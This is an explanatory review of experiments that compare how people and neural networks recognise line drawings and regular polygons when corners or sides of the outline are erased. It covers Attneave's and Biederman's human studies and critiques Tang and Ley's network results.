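# How machine recognition of simple shapes differs from human perception when images are degraded

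## What is compared, and how such experiments work

Research on degraded images compares how well people and computer vision models recognise a picture after an experimenter has damaged it. For example, an experimenter can draw a regular octagon in thin black line on white and erase half of its outline in more than one way. Erasing the area around each corner leaves eight short, separate strokes from the middles of the sides. Erasing the middle of each side leaves eight shallow Vs. Both drawings lose the same length of line. Researchers can then test whether a person and a neural network, a program that has learned to classify images from labelled examples, still recognise each drawing as an octagon. If both do, researchers can also test whether they rely on the same parts of the remaining outline.

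Tang and Ley (2023) gave networks this test in *Degraded Polygons Raise Fundamental Questions of Neural Network Perception*, following experiments that the psychologist Irving Biederman ran on people in the 1980s. A figure's contour is the line that bounds it. Corner deletion erases the contour around the corners, and side deletion erases the middles of the sides. The deletion proportion is the share of the contour that has been erased, here 50%.

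A viewer could identify the damaged octagon in several ways. One is to count the fragments, since both drawings have eight. If the corners survive, the angle at one corner is enough, because it is 135 degrees in an octagon, about 129 in a heptagon and 120 in a hexagon. The viewer could also join the pieces and see the figure as a whole. The angle is a local feature, meaning a property of one small patch of the image, while the global shape is the arrangement of all the parts relative to one another. Much of the debate among researchers is about whether a given network relies on local features or global shape.

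### Ways of damaging a picture

Degradation means any controlled damage to an image, such as erasing one stretch of the outline at each corner or on each side. An experimenter can also break the whole contour into pieces separated by gaps. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) did this to pictures of everyday objects in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. They used either short segments that follow the direction of the line or dots, which have no direction, and varied how many pieces remained. Contour integration is the joining of such pieces into one continuous outline.

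Other manipulations keep most of the line but change how it is drawn or where it is placed. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox of image sets based on 30 psychological findings, includes drawings with dotted outlines and objects whose top half is mirrored left to right. Mirroring keeps nearly all of an object's local features but disrupts its global shape.

Noise, blur and low contrast affect the whole image. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) applied all three in graded steps in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of each pixel by a random amount within set bounds, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or fully white. Blur removes fine detail but keeps the coarse layout. Contrast reduction shrinks the difference between light and dark, and the study lowered contrast from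 100% to 1%. Because none of these methods targets corners or sides, they are better suited to measuring how much damage a viewer tolerates than to finding which parts of the outline the viewer needed.

Experimenters test these models on simple shapes such as octagons, rather than photographs, mainly because photographs contain too many clues. An animal's fur, its outline and the field behind it all point to the same label, so a network that relies on fur and a person who relies on outline will agree on nearly every picture. Biscione and colleagues make this criticism of most existing comparisons of networks with human vision. A bare polygon has no texture or background, and it has an exact right answer. A short program can also produce thousands of examples with precisely 30% or 50% of the contour missing, wherever the experimenter chooses.

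Most networks learn from photographs, which look nothing like line drawings, so a network's failure on a broken octagon could be a failure on line drawings in general. The score on intact figures is therefore an important baseline. People can also struggle to tell a heptagon from an octagon at a glance, even when the whole outline is visible.

### Testing people

Experimenters can let participants say whatever comes to mind (free naming) or have them choose from a fixed list of answers (forced choice). Free naming is closer to ordinary seeing but awkward to compare with a model's answers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, sort pictures into 1,000 narrow categories, including over a hundred dog breeds, while a person looking at a German shepherd says "dog". Geirhos and colleagues avoided this mismatch by grouping ImageNet categories under 16 everyday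 names and having both people and networks choose among those.

*Can you hear me now?* (2020) argues that human perceptual knowledge is often partial or hard to put into words, so a test that relies on descriptions can underestimate it. Someone asked to name the broken octagon freely might call it "a sort of circle" and still pick it out correctly from a row of polygons.

Forced choice brings guessing with it. Chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give, is 6.25% with 16 options, 8.33% with 12 and 50% with two. A score of 60% is therefore feeble in a two-way test and respectable in a 16-way one. A common correction subtracts chance from the score and divides by the room above chance:

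corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This correction for chance turns 60% accuracy into 0.20 with two options and about 0.57 with 16. However, if the test set has equally many images of each kind, a network that answers "octagon" for every image also scores exactly at chance, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether a network is answering randomly or repeating one answer.

A typical trial in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier study with a similar design, lasts 2.2 seconds. Participants see a square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and a patch of noise for another 200, then have 1,500 milliseconds to click on an answer. The patch of noise, called a mask, immediately replaces the image and interferes with any further processing of it. Experimenters often use "1/f" or pink noise, in which coarse blotches are stronger than fine grain.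 Exposures can be much shorter than 200 milliseconds. *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) uses durations from 10 to 100 milliseconds.

Visual signals travel forward from the eye through a series of brain areas, but they also travel back from later areas to earlier ones. Most of the networks in these comparisons have no such feedback and process an image in one forward pass. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, therefore advises brief exposure and a mask, to limit people to something like a forward pass as well. Geirhos and colleagues say only that the mask minimises feedback as far as such methods can. Brief exposure also matters for the octagon because a person with unlimited time can count its eight sides.

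It can also be fair to compare a model with a person who isn't rushed. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about images under four conditions, with the image visible for either 80 milliseconds or as long as the participant wanted, and the question coming either before or after the image. For judging vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, they recommend putting the question first and setting no time limit, because this best matches how experimenters test the models. This doesn't really contradict Lindsay's advice, because experimenters need the mask to test whether a network resembles the early stages of human vision, but not to test whether a model can replace a person at a task.

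A human score means little unless the test conditions are known. Kang and colleagues want researchers to report the exposure time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of participants per item and how much participants agreed.

### Testing models

The experiments have usually tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of numbers that responds strongly wherever the patch beneath it contains a certain pattern, such as a dark edge slanting to the right. The responses at all positions form a map of where that pattern occurs. A pooling step shrinks the map by keeping only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, and the next layer applies new filters to the result. As Lindsay explains, units deeper in the network draw on larger regions and respond to more complex features, until a final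 layer with one unit per category gives the answer. For the octagon, early layers can detect strokes and corners, but no unit in them covers a large figure from edge to edge.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, as Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The patches are normally 16 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position and then applies self-attention, which recomputes every patch's numbers as a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. As a result, even the lowest layers combine nearby and distant information, as Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, whereas the early layers of a convolutional network can combine only nearby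 information. A vision transformer could therefore relate opposite corners of the octagon in its first layer. Whether it does so depends on its training, since it has to learn nearly all spatial relations from examples.

Almost all of these models are first pretrained, usually on ImageNet, a set of just over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, none of which is a polygon. The experimenter therefore replaces the network's final layer with one that has an output for each polygon and trains the network further, which is called fine-tuning. In the basic design, fine-tuning uses only intact figures. Once the network can classify new intact figures almost without error, the experimenter stops training and tests it on damaged ones.

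Keeping the damaged figures out of training is essential, because a network trained on half-erased octagons might have learned only what half-erased octagons look like. The comparison is still not quite fair, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the laboratory, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. That experience surely includes many half-hidden objects.

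Zero-shot testing skips the extra training. An ImageNet network can be tested this way only on pictures from categories it already has, such as a broken drawing of a dog. With a vision-language model, the experimenter can type a question about the octagon. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that comparisons become uneven when people receive instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither. The survey also discusses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what is actually done under particular conditions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. A model may fail because of the wording of the question or the required form of the answer.

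Experimenters can also bypass the network's own answer by fitting a linear decoder, a simple classifier, to the activity inside the network while leaving the network itself unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) presents this as a tool for studying what each layer contributes. If the decoder can tell octagons from hexagons, the activity must contain that information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. The results also depend on the decoder's training images. Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted their decoders on fragmented pictures, 120 at each level of fragmentation, whereas their zero-shot models had no such training.

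The last method needs no classification at all. When an image enters a network, every unit in a given layer takes on some value, and the values together form a list, or vector. Cosine similarity measures how far two such vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the vectors unit by unit and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. Suppose a layer had three units and an intact octagon gave the values (3, 4, 0). A damaged octagon that gave (1.5, 2, 0) would have a similarity of 1 to the intact one, because the pattern is the same at half the strength. If the same fragments, jumbled, gave (4, 0, 3), their similarity to the intact octagon would be 12/25, or 0.48. Real layers are far larger. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) used a layer of 2,048 units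 for its main network.

The jumbled control is needed because two black drawings on white may produce similar activity whatever they depict. A similarity of 0.9 between the broken and intact octagon therefore can't be interpreted until the experimenter knows the score for the jumbled version. *Finding Closure* (2024) subtracts the similarity between the disordered fragments and the complete figure from the similarity between the aligned fragments and the complete figure, which gives 0.52 in the toy example. This method has no direct human counterpart, because nobody can read off a person's internal vector in this way. Psychologists often measure reaction times, but Kim and colleagues note that these are uninformative for a purely forward network, whose response does not develop over time.

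### Three ways to differ

People and models can differ in accuracy, in how fast accuracy falls as the damage grows, and in which parts of the image they use. Accuracy at a single level of damage is the easiest of these to report, but also the most likely to be misread. People and models may both score near 100% on undamaged images and near chance when almost everything is erased, so any gap between them will appear only at levels in between.

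Experimenters therefore test many levels of degradation and plot accuracy as a curve. Suppose a person scores 98% on intact octagons, 95% with a quarter of the contour gone and 70% with half gone, while a network scores 100%, 72% and 70%. Their scores are equal with half the contour gone, but the network lost 28 of its 30 points when the first quarter was removed, which matters to anyone who plans to use it on slightly imperfect images. Lonnqvist and colleagues also fit a line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of fragments, so that they can compare slopes.

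The score and the curve may not show which parts of the image the person or network relied on. Suppose a person names 90% of the octagons that keep their corners and 50% of those that keep only the middles of their sides, and a network does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. Even if they matched at every level of damage, their scores would differ on any new set of pictures in which the corners were damaged most. Athreya and Malladi (2026) make the general point in *More Accurate, Less Human* that identical answers can come from quite different perceptual organisations of the same image.

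Finding which parts of a shape a person or model relies on requires a dedicated experiment, most directly one that deletes equal amounts of contour in different places. Researchers can also check whether people and models fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls error consistency. The classification image technique takes more work. It adds random noise to the picture over many trials and averages the results to find which pixels make a given answer more or less likely. It works on both people and networks, though Kim and colleagues object that it identifies only the influential places in the image and does not examine the internal representation.

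## Which parts of an outline people need

Researchers need to know which parts of a broken shape people rely on before they can judge whether a network relies on the same ones. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s and still disagree. In some experiments people recognize shapes best when the corners survive, and in others when the straighter stretches between them do.

### Attneave's cat

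The case for corners starts with *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (Attneave, 1954), which applied information theory to pictures. In information theory, a signal carries little information if the receiver could have predicted it. Attneave imagined someone guessing the colours of a picture one cell at a time, across 4,000 cells. The picture shows a black ink bottle on a brown desk against a white wall. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but the six people who tried it made between 13 and 26. Their mistakes fell mostly at the edges of the coloured areas, especially where an edge changed direction, because a straight edge is easy to predict.

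Attneave concluded that an outline carries most of its information at corners and sharp bends, where its direction changes fastest. He asked 80 people to copy each of 16 shapes using only ten dots, and then to mark on the original where each dot belonged. Most of the dots went where the outline was least straight. He also picked out the 38 points where the contour of a sleeping cat curved most and joined them with straight lines, and the resulting drawing still looks like a cat.

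The cat became famous, but it is weak evidence. Kurbat (1993) pointed out in *The Role of Curvature in Representing Shapes for Recognition* that Attneave had no second drawing to compare it with. The computer vision researcher David Lowe later made a cat by joining the points halfway between the sharpest bends, and thought it looked just as recognisable. Greene and Ogden (2012) add in *Evaluating the contribution of shape attributes to recognition* that Attneave's drawing could equally show that people recognise things from the position, length and slant of straight lines. Feldman and Singh note that Attneave drew the cat by hand from his own pet.

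The dot task has a different problem. People placed their dots while looking at the whole outline, so they chose the points they thought summed up the shape. Those may not be the points whose removal would make the shape hardest to recognize.

Kurbat ran the comparison that Attneave had left out. For each of 28 objects, a computer made one drawing by joining the points of sharpest bending and another by joining the points halfway between them. Thirty-six students read a name, saw a drawing for 200 milliseconds and decided whether the two matched. For objects that bend only at a few sharp points, such as an arrow, students correctly accepted 96.8% of the drawings made from the sharp points and 47.9% of those made from the halfway points, about what guessing would give. For objects that bend gently all the way round, the figures were 92.0% and 87.8%, which was not a reliable difference. Attneave's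 cat is one of these gentle shapes, so Lowe's cat was not a good test of the idea. A polygon is the opposite extreme, since it bends only at its corners.

However, Kurbat's drawings had no gaps. Joining the halfway points of an arrow produces a different, blunter figure, so the experiment compared good and bad copies of a shape. To find out which parts of an outline people need, researchers have to erase some of them.

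### Biederman's line drawings

Biederman (1987) designed the best-known erasing experiment, reported in *Recognition-by-Components*, to test his theory that people recognise an object by splitting its image into simple volumes where the outline bends sharply inwards. He called these volumes geons, and they include blocks, cylinders and cones. On this theory, about 36 kinds of geon are enough for all objects because their arrangement also distinguishes one object from another. For example, an arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc attached to the top makes a pail.

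A viewer identifies each geon from properties of its edges that rarely change with the angle of view, such as whether they are straight or curved, run parallel, or end at the same point. Vertices, the points where edges meet, help to show what kind of volume is present, so Biederman expected their loss to impair recognition. He expected a gap in the middle of a line to do less harm, because the viewer can continue the line across it.

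Biederman and Thomas Blickle tested which parts of an outline people need in 1985, using line drawings of 18 objects. They never published the study separately, so the 1987 article is the source for it. They removed 25%, 45% or 65% of the contour, either at the vertices or in the middle of the lines, which amounts to corner deletion or side deletion. People saw each drawing for 100, 200 or 750 milliseconds and named the object as fast as they could.

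When 65% of the contour was deleted and people had 100 milliseconds to look, their error rate was 54% after corner deletion and 31% after side deletion. Later authors usually cite this result, and Tang and Ley took it as their human baseline for networks. But it comes from only one of the nine combinations of damage and viewing time. With less damage or a longer look, the location of the gaps made only a slight difference to accuracy. At 750 milliseconds, errors fell below 10% for both kinds of damage, so people could evidently manage without the corners if they had most of a second.

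Naming speed showed a more consistent advantage for drawings that kept their corners, except in the combination with the large difference in errors. Biederman attributed this exception to the errors, since people gave few correct answers for the drawings without corners and only correct answers count towards naming time. He concluded that people can fill in either kind of gap within a second, but that missing corners disrupt recognition more.

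A separate experiment in the same article gave far more dramatic results, and the two are easy to confuse. Biederman made two damaged versions of each of 35 objects. In the "recoverable" version, the gaps mostly fell in the middle of lines. In the "nonrecoverable" version, he erased the contour at the inward bends so that the remaining ends lined up with the wrong lines. On a cup, for example, the curve of the handle ran smoothly into the back of the rim, which encourages viewers to join two parts that should be separate. He also altered vertices and introduced symmetrical or parallel lines absent from the real object.

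The median error rate for naming the nonrecoverable drawings was 100%, and for most objects, five seconds of viewing brought no improvement. Even people who had seen the intact pictures beforehand got more than 60% wrong. But these drawings had both lost their corners and gained false joins, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the missing corners alone. Biederman and Blickle ran their 18-object experiment to separate the two effects, and found that removing the false joins removed most of the difficulty.

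The recoverable drawings also show that raw error percentages mean little outside their own experiment. At 100 milliseconds, people made 65% errors on these drawings, about twice the 31% that Biederman and Blickle recorded at the same exposure with 65% of the contour missing. Both sets of drawings had their gaps mainly in the middle of lines. When a network and people are tested on different pictures, the pictures alone can be expected to produce differences of that size.

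People also rely more on corners when they recognize printed letters, which are flat like polygons, but the effect is much smaller. Students took an average of 465 milliseconds to name intact letters aloud, 476 when the letters had gaps in the middle of their strokes, and 483 when the same amount of ink was missing from the corners. When the letters were flashed for 50 milliseconds, the difference between the two kinds of gap grew from 7 to 10 milliseconds, and the error rate was 1.8% for letters without corners and 0.7% for letters without the middles. When students read whole words with no time limit, the position of the gaps made no reliable difference, presumably because knowing the word makes up for a damaged letter. The effect returned when the words appeared for only 50 milliseconds.

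### Evidence for the straight parts

Kennedy and Domander (1985) reached the opposite conclusion to Attneave's in three experiments, which De Winter and Wagemans (2008) recount in *Perceptual saliency of points along the contour of everyday objects*. They showed people only short pieces of the contours in a small set of drawings of familiar things, including a box, a stove and a window. People did worst with pieces from the places where the contour turned most, better with pieces from the midpoints between those places, and best with pieces from between the turns and the midpoints. The psychologists argued that viewers extend each piece across the gap beside it, and do this more accurately when the gaps are small. On this account, the pieces should be spread evenly along the outline, even if that means losing every corner.

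A handful of drawings is weak evidence, so Panis, De Winter and colleagues (2008) repeated the comparison with 186 objects in *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of fragmented outline versions*. They used outlines with no interior lines and kept 15% to 30% of each contour, either around the points that earlier participants had marked as salient, usually sharp bends, or around the points midway between them. The 202 student participants could look at each picture for up to five seconds before typing a name.

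People named objects correctly 62.7% of the time from the straighter pieces and 56.0% of the time from the curved ones, and the straighter pieces led to better performance at every amount of visible contour. The advantage varied by object, with 117 easier to name from the straighter pieces, 63 easier from the curved pieces, and 6 showing no difference. Panis and colleagues compared the 47 most extreme objects on each side and found that those easier to name from straighter pieces had longer outlines with more bends and more distinct parts, while those easier to name from curved pieces were simpler and more compact.

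Longer pieces did not always help. For about 51 objects, naming accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points at some step where the pieces grew. This is hard to reconcile with Kennedy and Domander's account, in which smaller gaps should never make an object harder to name. Panis and colleagues think that people also respond to relations between pieces that are not neighbours on the outline, such as symmetry between the left and right sides, and that lengthening a piece can disrupt these relations.

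Panis and colleagues explain the split by distinguishing two steps. The viewer first has to group the pieces into a shape and then match that shape to something in memory. A complicated outline is hard to group, and straight pieces help because they relate to one another more clearly and their continuation is easier to predict. Once grouped, a complicated outline is easy to match because it resembles few other objects. A simple outline is easy to group but resembles many objects, and curved pieces help the viewer decide between them because they mark exactly where parts begin and end. The explanation is tentative, as the researchers acknowledge. They developed it after seeing the results, and none of their measures of shape correlated strongly with the advantage of one kind of piece over the other.

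Their second experiment used figures closer to polygons. They redrew each object with straight lines between the salient points, much as Attneave had done with his cat, and then kept either the corners or the middles of the sides, which amounts to side deletion or corner deletion on irregular polygons. The 231 students who named the objects still did better with the middles, but only by 56.8% to 54.8%, and the difference was reliable at just one of three amounts of visible contour. Ninety objects were easier to identify from the middles and 88 from the corners. If people depended strongly on corners whenever a figure has straight sides, this experiment should have shown it.

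Kennedy and Domander's critics had also objected that Attneave spoke of points, whereas a short dash shows which way the contour is heading. In a third experiment, Panis and colleagues therefore reduced the pieces to dots. The salient points now did better than the midpoints, with 17.4% of objects named correctly against 12.8%, though both scores are poor. Showing both sets of dots together raised the figure to 38.9%.

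Attneave may therefore be right about which positions matter, even if bends make worse fragments than straighter stretches do. Replacing the dots with pieces that covered 15% of the contour raised accuracy by about 42 percentage points for the midpoints and 29 for the salient points. A short straight piece points accurately towards the next one, but the two ends of a short curved piece point in different directions.

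### Why the results differ

Panis and colleagues blame the older contradiction mainly on the choice of objects, since both earlier teams used few drawings, all of similar complexity. They also criticise both teams for not controlling how the fragments were distributed. These criticisms are fair, but the experiments also differ in other ways that matter at least as much for comparisons with machines.

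The most obvious difference between the studies is viewing time. Biederman and Blickle found a large effect on accuracy only at 100 milliseconds, while Panis and colleagues allowed up to five seconds. Corners may help people in a glimpse, and the advantage may disappear or reverse once they have time to join the pieces. Neither result rules this out.

The two teams also removed different things. Biederman's drawings had interior lines, and many of their vertices were places where three edges meet, such as the corner of a box, which show how surfaces fit together in depth. The corners in the outlines used by Panis and colleagues join only two lines, so erasing corners removes more information from Biederman's drawings than from these outlines.

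The direction a corner points may also matter. In *Shape recognition*, Schmidtmann, Jennings and Kingdom (2015) separated convex parts of an outline, which bulge outwards, from concave parts, which bend inwards. They generated smooth, unfamiliar shapes so that observers could not rely on knowing the object. Observers saw fragments of one shape for 400 milliseconds and then, after a short blank, two complete outlines in new sizes and positions. They had to pick the outline that the fragments came from.

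With fragments the size of a dot, observers were right 80.7% of the time for convex points, 58.1% for concave points and 57.7% for points in between. Correcting for the 50% chance of guessing right gives about 0.61, 0.16 and 0.15, a much wider gap. Longer fragments hardly improved the convex scores, while scores for the other two kinds rose steadily and caught up at the longest lengths. The main experiment had only three participants, though each did many trials. A fourth person showed the same pattern with the presentation time cut to 180 milliseconds.

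Schmidtmann and colleagues explain the convex advantage with a simple model that joins the ends of the fragments with straight lines and picks the outline most like the resulting polygon. Convex points work well in this model because they mark the outer limits of a shape, like pegs with a rubber band stretched around them. The model closely matched the human scores without any adjustable settings. Schmidtmann and colleagues also cite Biederman as showing that losing convex regions does the most harm, but Biederman compared vertices with the middles of lines and did not test outward and inward corners separately, so his data are not really evidence about convexity.

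Some evidence also suggests that curvature matters less than all these researchers assume. Greene and Ogden drew 376 shapes as rows of dots along their contours and had 80 people name them. In one condition, all the dots of a shape flashed at once for 50 millionths of a second, and most shapes were still easy to name. For the 338 shapes they could measure properly, complexity, average curvature, number of bends and symmetry together accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in how recognisable a shape was in this condition. This makes it doubtful that the amount of bending in an outline determines how easily people recognise it. It doesn't show which parts people need most, because every shape kept dots all the way round.

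### What this predicts for regular polygons

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people name regular polygons with their corners or sides erased. Panis and colleagues left squares and circles out of their set because such simple outlines could stand for too many things. The nearest direct test is *The relative roles of vertices and sides in determining perceptual centres*, in which people judged the centres of five polygons shown whole, with only their sides or with only their corners. Compared with whole figures, their judgements were less accurate and more variable with only the corners, but no worse with only the sides. This suggests that the sides matter more for finding the centre, but a person could locate a figure's centre accurately and still misname the figure.

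Any prediction for polygons must therefore be inferred from experiments on other shapes. Biederman's reason for expecting corners to matter does not apply to a flat shape such as a regular octagon. A regular polygon has no inward bends at which to split it, and its corners join only two lines, whereas each of his volumes shows at least one corner where three lines meet. The results with letters suggest that polygons might still show a small corner advantage.

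The fragments left by side deletion are more informative than those left by corner deletion, because a single corner can identify a regular polygon, while the middle of a side is a straight stroke that could come from any of them. This advantage shrinks as the number of sides grows. The corners of a triangle and a square differ by 30 degrees, but those of a heptagon and an octagon differ by about 6, which is hard to see in a short V during a 100-millisecond glimpse.

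Attneave's reasoning also implies that the corners of a regular polygon matter less than his slogan suggests. He noted that 13 identical right angles along a stepped edge carry far less than 13 times the information of one, because the viewer soon predicts the rest. A regular polygon's corners are also identical and evenly spaced, so once the viewer has seen the first corner and side, the remaining corners add little beyond confirming the pattern.

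The gaps are a further consideration, and here some geometry helps. Take a regular polygon with n sides of length s, and let p be the deletion proportion. The straight-line distance that a viewer has to bridge between neighbouring pieces is

after side deletion: p × s

after corner deletion: p × s × cos(180° / n)

The second formula holds because corner deletion removes half of p × s on either side of each corner, so the two loose ends and the missing corner form a triangle with two equal sides. For a triangle the cosine is 0.5, so corner deletion leaves gaps half as wide as side deletion does. For an octagon it is 0.92, and the gaps are nearly the same. But the contour runs straight across the gap after side deletion, while after corner deletion it has to turn, by 120 degrees in a triangle and 45 in an octagon. If gap size matters most, as Kennedy and Domander thought, corner deletion should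 be the milder damage, especially for triangles. If people mainly continue lines in the direction they are already going, side deletion should be milder.

When a shape's corners are deleted, a viewer can still locate each one by extending the neighbouring sides until they meet, so the deletion does not create the false joins of Biederman's nonrecoverable drawings. A viewer who rounds off the gaps instead will see something close to a circle. This would hardly affect recognition of a triangle, because its three long strokes are distinctive, but it could easily make a heptagon and an octagon look alike.

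The experiments with dots carry over badly to regular polygons. Joining the midpoints of a regular polygon's sides produces a smaller polygon with the same number of sides, rotated by half the angle between neighbouring corners. The midpoints of a square, for example, form a diamond. If the task is to count the sides, dots at the midpoints should therefore be as useful as dots at the corners, whatever Schmidtmann and colleagues found for irregular shapes. Kurbat's halfway points ruined the shape of an arrow, but those of an octagon would still form an octagon. When half the contour is erased, the model of Schmidtmann and colleagues cannot distinguish missing corners from missing middles of sides. It uses only the ends of the remaining pieces, which lie a quarter of a side from the nearest corner in both cases.

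The spacing of the pieces would survive both kinds of damage too. Dickinson, Bell and Badcock (2013), in *Near Their Thresholds for Detection, Shapes Are Discriminated by the Angular Separation*, showed four observers circles with barely visible bumps. The observers could distinguish wide from narrow spacing as soon as they could see the bumps, provided there were at least two. They could not reliably distinguish three bumps from six when the spacing was the same. So people seem to respond to the angle between neighbouring corners, measured at the centre of the figure, rather than the number of corners. Neighbouring pieces of a damaged polygon are 45 degrees apart in an octagon and about 51 in a heptagon, whether the surviving pieces are corners or sides. The shapes in the study were nearly circular, though, and Dickinson and colleagues say the finding still needs testing on shapes that people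 can see clearly.

With most of the contour gone and about 100 milliseconds to look, people will probably name polygons somewhat better from their corners than from the middles of their sides. The results with Biederman's drawings and with the letters both support this, as does the study by Panis and colleagues, in which simple outlines tended to be easier to recognise from curved pieces. With a second or more to look, the difference in accuracy should be small and could go either way. People should also confuse heptagons with octagons, whether the corners or the middles of the sides are missing.

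## Polygons with their corners or sides erased

Tang and Ley appear to have published the only experiment that compares deleting corners with deleting sides on regular polygons, which they presented in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They tested neural networks and concluded that networks and people respond to the two kinds of damage in opposite ways. However, their data on people come from an older experiment that used entirely different pictures. The network measurements are still useful, though some of them don't fit the conclusion either.

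### How the program erases the outline

Earlier experimenters damaged their drawings by hand. Tang and Ley wrote a program that draws a regular polygon in black on white and then erases the line inside a set of circles, one for each side of the polygon. For corner deletion the circles sit on the corners, and for side deletion they sit on the midpoints of the sides. All the circles in a figure have the same radius:

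r = pP / (2N)

Here N is the number of sides, P is the length of the whole outline and p is the deletion proportion.

A circle centred on the middle of a side removes a length r in each direction along that side, and one centred on a corner removes a length r from each of the two sides that meet there. Each circle therefore removes 2r of line, so N circles remove 2Nr, which equals pP.

For example, a regular octagon with an outline 400 pixels long has sides of 50 pixels. With p = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 400 / 16 = 12.5 pixels, and half of every side disappears in both versions. Side deletion leaves eight Vs with arms 12.5 pixels long, and corner deletion leaves eight strokes 25 pixels long.

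A viewer can still work out the number of sides, N, whether the corners or the sides are erased, because one piece remains for each side. The interior angle, 180(N − 2)/N degrees, also gives N. It is visible when the sides are erased, and can be worked out from the slant of neighbouring strokes when the corners are erased. A perfect viewer would therefore score 100% at every level of damage.

The angle becomes harder to measure as the pieces shrink. At 70% deletion, the arms of the octagon's Vs are 7.5 pixels long, and changing the octagon's corner angle to a heptagon's would move the tip of one arm, relative to the other, by about 0.8 of a pixel. The strokes left by corner deletion are twice as long as those arms, so their slant is easier to measure. Therefore, when the same amount of contour is deleted, only the number of pieces is equally available in both versions.

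### What the networks scored

Tang and Ley tested four pretrained networks: the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (with 18 and 50 layers), a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer. The last two both cut the image into patches, but MLP-Mixer combines the patches using the same weights for every image, while a vision transformer computes new weights each time. Tang and Ley fine-tuned all four networks on whole polygons until they classified more than 99.7% correctly, then tested them with 10% to 70% of the contour missing. Because the networks classified whole polygons so accurately, their later failures can't come from a general inability to handle line drawings.

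The clearest figures are for the ResNet-18 that had learned from ImageNet photographs. Tang and Ley give its accuracy separately for each polygon. The averages across polygons are roughly as follows:

| Contour erased | Side deletion (corners remain) | Corner deletion (middles of sides remain) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 91% |
| 50% | 39% | 43% |
| 60% | 22% | 19% |

At 30% deletion, the network does far better without the corners than without the middles of the sides. Corrected for chance (16.7%, with six possible answers), it scores 0.89 without the corners and 0.52 without the middles. At 50%, the difference nearly disappears, with corrected scores of 0.32 and 0.27. At 60%, the order reverses, but both scores are so close to chance that the reversal means little.

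The corner-deletion score more than halves between 30% and 50%. A researcher would therefore report a huge effect after testing only at 30%, but almost none after testing only at 50%. In the datasheet that accompanies the images, *Recognition-by-Components Degraded Polygons*, Tang and Ley write that networks "consistently rely more on edges than corners", but "consistently" is too strong even for their main example.

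The number of shapes in the test is also unclear. Tang and Ley mention seven classes but list only six, from triangles to octagons. The datasheet has the same inconsistency. It describes a dataset of 1,260,000 images spread evenly over seven shapes, nine levels of damage and two kinds of deletion, or exactly 10,000 per combination. But it also describes a run of 6,000 images with 1,000 of each shape, which implies six shapes. If there was a seventh shape, chance level would be 14.3%, and the corrected scores would hardly change.

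### When every shape becomes a square

As more of the contour disappears, ResNet-18 gives the same one or two answers for almost every image. Tang and Ley write that it defaults to triangles at 70% deletion, but their accuracy figures show it defaulting to squares.

An average score of 39% need not mean that the network recognises each polygon about two times in five, and a high score on squares may only mean that "square" is its default answer. A network that called every image a square would get only the squares right, which averages 16.7% over six shapes. A network that recognised triangles perfectly and called everything else a square would average 33%.

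One plausible explanation lies in how the final layer chooses. It gives each class c a score by multiplying the network's internal vector h by a list of weights w_c and adding a fixed offset b_c:

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

The model picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that damage shifts the internal vector by roughly the same vector d for every polygon. The score of each class c then changes by about w_c · d, whatever shape is in the picture. When d is small, the differences between shapes still decide the answer, but when d is large, the model picks the class with the largest w_c · d for every polygon.

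A common change of this kind is likely because whole polygons have no loose line ends. Any partial deletion gives an N-sided polygon 2N of them, so a damaged octagon has 16 loose ends, a feature that never occurred in fine-tuning. The network also has no way to reject a picture, whereas Biederman (1987) reports that people who could not recognise his hardest drawings mostly said they didn't know and rarely named a wrong object.

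If this explanation is right, the network's internal activity could still distinguish the polygons even when its outputs do not. A linear decoder fitted to that activity would test this. A simpler check would be to adjust only the six offsets, using a separate set of damaged images, so that the network stops favouring one class. If accuracy recovered, the failure would be mostly in the final choice; otherwise, it would more likely be in the earlier layers.

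### What the 30% result can and cannot show

Tang and Ley interpret the advantage after corner deletion as reliance on the sides, which is the natural reading. However, corner deletion also leaves narrower gaps than side deletion at the same percentage. Its gaps are cos(180° / N) times as wide, an average of 0.78 over the six polygons, so corner deletion at 30% leaves gaps about as wide as those from side deletion at 23.5%.

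Gap width probably explains a small part of the 31-point difference, but nobody has tested this. Under side deletion, ResNet-18's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 60% as the proportion deleted rises from zero to 30%. If that fall is steady, deleting 6.5 percentage points less would restore about 9 points of accuracy.

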